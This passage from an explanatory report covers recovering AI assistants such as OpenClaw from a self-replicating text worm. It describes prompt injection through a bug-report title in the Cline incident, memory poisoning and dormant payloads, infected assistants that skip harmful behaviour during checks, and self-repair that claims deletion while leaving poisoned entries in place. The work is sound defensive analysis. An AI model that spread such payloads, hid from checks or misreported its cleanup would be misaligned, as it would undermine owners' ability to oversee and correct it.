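2. **Save evidence.** She copies the startup files, notes, skills, schedules, transcripts and logs to a drive the assistant can't reach. The later steps destroy this material, and she needs it to work out when the payload arrived and where the assistant sent it. OpenClaw's default log folder is a temporary one that many computers empty when they restart, so she should copy the logs before rebooting.
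3. **Restore the startup files.** She replaces them with a *known-good copy*, a saved version from before the infection that she has checked to be clean. Replacing whole files is safer than deleting suspicious lines, because a reworded payload may not look suspicious. These files come first because they would load if anything started the assistant by accident.
4. **Clear memory and searchable stores.** According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), one stored item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. Anna has to delete the infected originals before she rebuilds an index, or the new index will contain the payload too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* advises rebuilding memories from records of known origin instead of restoring a whole database unread.
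5. **Remove skills and scheduled tasks.** She uninstalls every skill, reinstalls only trusted versions of the ones she needs, and checks everything that runs on a timer or at startup. The same paper describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from May 2026 that added a command to a coding assistant's settings so that its password stealer ran again whenever a session began. Clearing the conversation history would not have removed that command.
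6. **Replace credentials.** Anna cancelled the old passwords and keys in step 1, but she installs new ones only now, because an infected assistant could leak them. OpenClaw's procedure changes credentials straight after the shutdown, which is safe only if the new ones stay off the infected machine.
7. **Check.** She connects the assistant to a private test chat, restarts it several times, sends it harmless messages and compares its files with the known-good copy. One quiet restart proves little, because an infected assistant may skip the harmful part and a carrier might never run it.
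8. **Reconnect.** She adds one channel at a time and waits between them, so that if the payload comes back she can tell which channel brought it. NIST advises fixing the root cause before a system returns to use. For Anna, that could mean locking the startup files or changing the model.

The order of steps 3 to 5 matters less than finishing all three while the assistant is off.

Anna's neighbours have to clean their assistants too. Suppose three of them haven't, and each contact with one of their assistants has a 40% chance of infecting hers once she rejoins the chat. If she has changed nothing else, her assistant has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>) of being reinfected after one contact with each.

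### One missed document

Suppose the payload reached Anna's assistant through the street chat on 1 June. The assistant also answers her e-mail and drafts documents in a folder she shares with Ben. On 12 June she notices an odd paragraph in one of the assistant's posts and works through the steps. She finds the payload in AGENTS.md and in two sent e-mails, restores the startup files, deletes the e-mails and rebuilds the mail index. The assistant passes her checks, and by 16 June she has reconnected everything.

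But on 5 June the assistant had also drafted a plan for the street party, with the payload in an appendix. Ben had since moved the plan into his own folder, so Anna didn't see it when she looked through the shared one. On 20 June she asks her assistant to turn Ben's plan into a shopping list. It opens the plan, reads the appendix and copies the payload into AGENTS.md. The next morning it posts the payload in the street chat.

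Restoring the startup files from a known-good copy had worked, but that copy didn't include the party plan, so the outbreak would have started again even if all the neighbours' assistants had been clean by then.

It is better to use the evidence from step 2 to list everything the assistant wrote or sent after 1 June, including files that other people have since moved or copied, than to search for the payload's exact words, which might miss a reworded copy. NIST similarly advises looking for signs of compromise on other potential targets as well as the known ones, and warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely.

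Even a careful search can miss something. If the assistant had put the payload in ten documents and Anna had a 95% chance of spotting each one, she would have a 40% chance of missing at least one. She could reduce the risk by reconnecting shared documents last and at first giving the assistant only files she has checked. Locked startup files would also have reduced the risk.

### Telling a payload from a preference

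Owners fill SOUL.md with instructions that would look strange to anyone else. A line such as "Always remind people about the residents' association" could be something the owner, Anna, wrote herself, or it could be what remains of a worm's payload after several hops.

Entries in memory can be even harder to judge. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, give the example of a PDF with a supplier's payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The assistant saves the details but drops the date, so an attacker's temporary instruction looks like an ordinary supplier preference. The entries planted in *MemoryGraft* (2025) are false records of successful work, which the assistant later imitates, and they contain no explicit harmful instructions. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) argues that dormant entries like these are indistinguishable from normal ones until something activates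 them, so a language model checking the memory can easily miss them.

An ordinary program can compare the files with a known-good copy and list the lines that have changed, so Anna has to judge perhaps ten lines instead of three hundred. She should leave out any changed line she doesn't remember writing. Retyping a lost preference takes a minute, while keeping a payload could mean starting the whole clean-up again.

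A company loses more under that rule if its assistants have built up months of useful notes. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes an automated audit that looks for the memories behind harmful behaviour, but acknowledges that it can delete useful memories and miss some poisoned ones. The audit also starts only after someone has seen harmful behaviour, so it might never start for a carrier.

### Backups made after the infection

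The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from unauthorised changes. With a text worm, the most recent backup may already contain the payload. If Anna's computer backs itself up every night and keeps each copy for a week, every copy she has on 12 June dates from after the infection on 1 June, and restoring any of them would restore the payload.

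She therefore needs older backups, and the transcripts from step 2 to work out which ones predate the infection. NIST also advises checking a backup for signs of compromise before using it. The date alone isn't enough, because the earliest copy of the payload she finds may not be the first that arrived.

The known-good copy also has to be stored where the assistant can't change it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration. This is easy for startup files, which are usually a few pages of text. Anna could save them on a USB stick the day she finishes setting up the assistant, or print them. If she has no clean copy, she can start from OpenClaw's default files and type her preferences in again.

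### Asking the assistant to inspect itself

Asking the assistant whether it is infected and telling it to remove anything suspicious is the easiest approach, but it is unreliable. The program loads the infected startup file before the assistant reads the question, so the payload can influence the answer.

Correcting an assistant in conversation may also leave the stored text unchanged. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tests for relapse after an assistant is explicitly corrected but the malicious memory stays in its store. In a relapse, later harmless tasks retrieve the memory and bring the bad behaviour back.

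Chen and colleagues measured how well assistants repair their own memory when asked. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with four memory systems and three models, making 24 combinations, on 310 cases each. Malicious content got into memory in 84% of cases. The assistants then received the same neutral request in every case, which didn't identify the bad entry. In 56% of the poisoned cases, they removed or neutralised the bad entry and kept every useful memory they were supposed to keep. In the rest, they left the bad entry active, lost a useful memory, or both.

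The repair rate differed by up to 41 percentage points between a program's built-in memory and an added one. The malicious entries did not copy themselves, so the figures may not apply to a text worm. Chen and colleagues judged success by what remained in the store and ignored the assistant's claims of deletion, and owners would do well to check the same way.

Some models remove payloads from their own files, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in "Mind Viruses", so asking an infected assistant to clean its files may help as an extra check. It would be safer to show the files to a separate assistant that has no memory, tools or access to channels. The payload could still mislead that assistant but couldn't spread through it. The line-by-line comparison is safer still, because no model has to read the files.

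### Who cleans a stranger's assistant

Anna can clean her own assistant but not Ben's. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation, which in practice leaves the cleaning to that person. This is partly reasonable, because only the owner has both the right to edit the files and some idea of what should be in them. But many owners won't know their assistant is infected, and some have forgotten it is running.

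OpenClaw's maintainers could reach many infected assistants through an update. A new version could keep a history of the startup files, show owners what had changed and offer to restore an earlier copy. An update that deleted known payloads without asking would clean more machines, but it could delete owners' own text and would miss reworded copies. The maintainers might not consider a text worm their responsibility. OpenClaw's *Incident response* separates security issues from reports that need only hardening or no action, and a worm that uses the program's normal features could end up in the second group.

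A model provider can't directly edit the files on the owner's disk. It could add an instruction telling the assistant to clean them, but that would change the files without the owner's permission.

### The Cline package

In February 2026, an attacker used an ordinary update to Cline's coding tool to install OpenClaw on users' machines. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account. The company had set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a prompt injection in a report's title could expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

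Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong access token and left the exposed one working. Its management page showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed the mistake. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, flagged the release after 14 minutes, but it remained the current version for almost eight hours.

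The commonly cited figure of 4,000 machines is based on about 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems also download packages, and one person may download a package twice, so the number of personal computers affected is uncertain.

Updating Cline replaced the bad version but left OpenClaw installed, as BeyondMachines' *Cline CLI supply chain attack* warned, so owners had to remove OpenClaw with a separate command. If somebody had used OpenClaw, that command probably wouldn't delete any startup files or notes it had created, or cancel any logins it had received. The command also didn't help owners who never heard about the problem. Lemmer-Webber believed in March that OpenClaw was still running on many of the machines without their owners' knowledge. She gave no count, and OpenClaw may have been installed but not running, since Rizwan describes only an installation.

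This clean-up was unusually easy because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, it arrived without a payload, and one command removed it. Each owner still had to learn about the incident and act. The clean-up would have been much harder if the attacker had included an infected SOUL.md.

The mistake with the token could also happen in step 6. An old password or key may still work after it disappears from a settings page, so Anna should test it by trying to use it, as Cline now does with its own credentials.

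The case also shows the danger of letting maintainers clean assistants through updates. If an update can rewrite every assistant's startup files, anyone who steals the maintainers' publishing credentials can publish an update that infects them all.

### Emotet and PlugX

Governments have removed ordinary malware from people's computers without asking each owner first. Two well-known cases are Emotet, a criminal network that installed other malware, and a version of PlugX, a spying tool that the US Justice Department linked to hackers working for the Chinese government.

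| | Emotet, 2021 | PlugX, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Police in eight countries | The FBI, working with French police and the security company Sekoia |
| How it worked | Police took over the control servers and made infected machines download a replacement file, which uninstalled Emotet on 25 April | The FBI sent the malware's own self-delete command through a control server that investigators had taken over |
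| Legal basis | Criminal investigations in several countries | Nine US court warrants, from August 2024 to January 2025 |
| Reach | Infected machines worldwide that still contacted the servers, out of more than 1.6 million infections counted over the previous months | About 4,258 computers in the United States |
| What it left | Other malware that Emotet had installed | Infected USB drives, which could bring PlugX back |

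The case for acting was strong because infected machines endangered other people and most owners didn't know about the malware. The FBI said it first tested the PlugX command, found that it didn't affect legitimate functions, and collected no content from the machines. It notified owners through their internet providers.

The removals also set an uncomfortable precedent, because officials changed software on computers whose owners were not suspected of anything, and most owners could object only afterwards. A faulty command could have broken a machine a hospital depended on. The Emotet file ran on computers in countries whose courts had not approved it. Removal also didn't protect anyone from a new infection, and Emotet's operators had rebuilt their network by November 2021.

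A text worm would be harder to remove this way. Both operations used servers that the malware already took commands from, but a worm that spreads by direct text has no such server. If a worm tells assistants to keep fetching a web page, officials could take over that page, but they would reach only the assistants that fetch it. PlugX also consisted of recognisable files that a fixed command could delete. To clean AGENTS.md, officials would have to read private instructions and decide which sentences belonged to the owner. This would be far more intrusive than sending a delete command, and more likely to damage something the owner wanted.

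Getting owners' permission in advance would answer part of the objection. NIST suggests that organisations consider authorising third parties, such as cloud providers, to remove certain kinds of incident automatically. OpenClaw could similarly ask each new owner, during installation, for permission to restore the last version of the startup files they approved if a known payload appears in them. The program could do this on the owner's machine, without sending the files to anyone. It would still miss unidentified payloads, and it could not clean the assistants of owners who refused permission.
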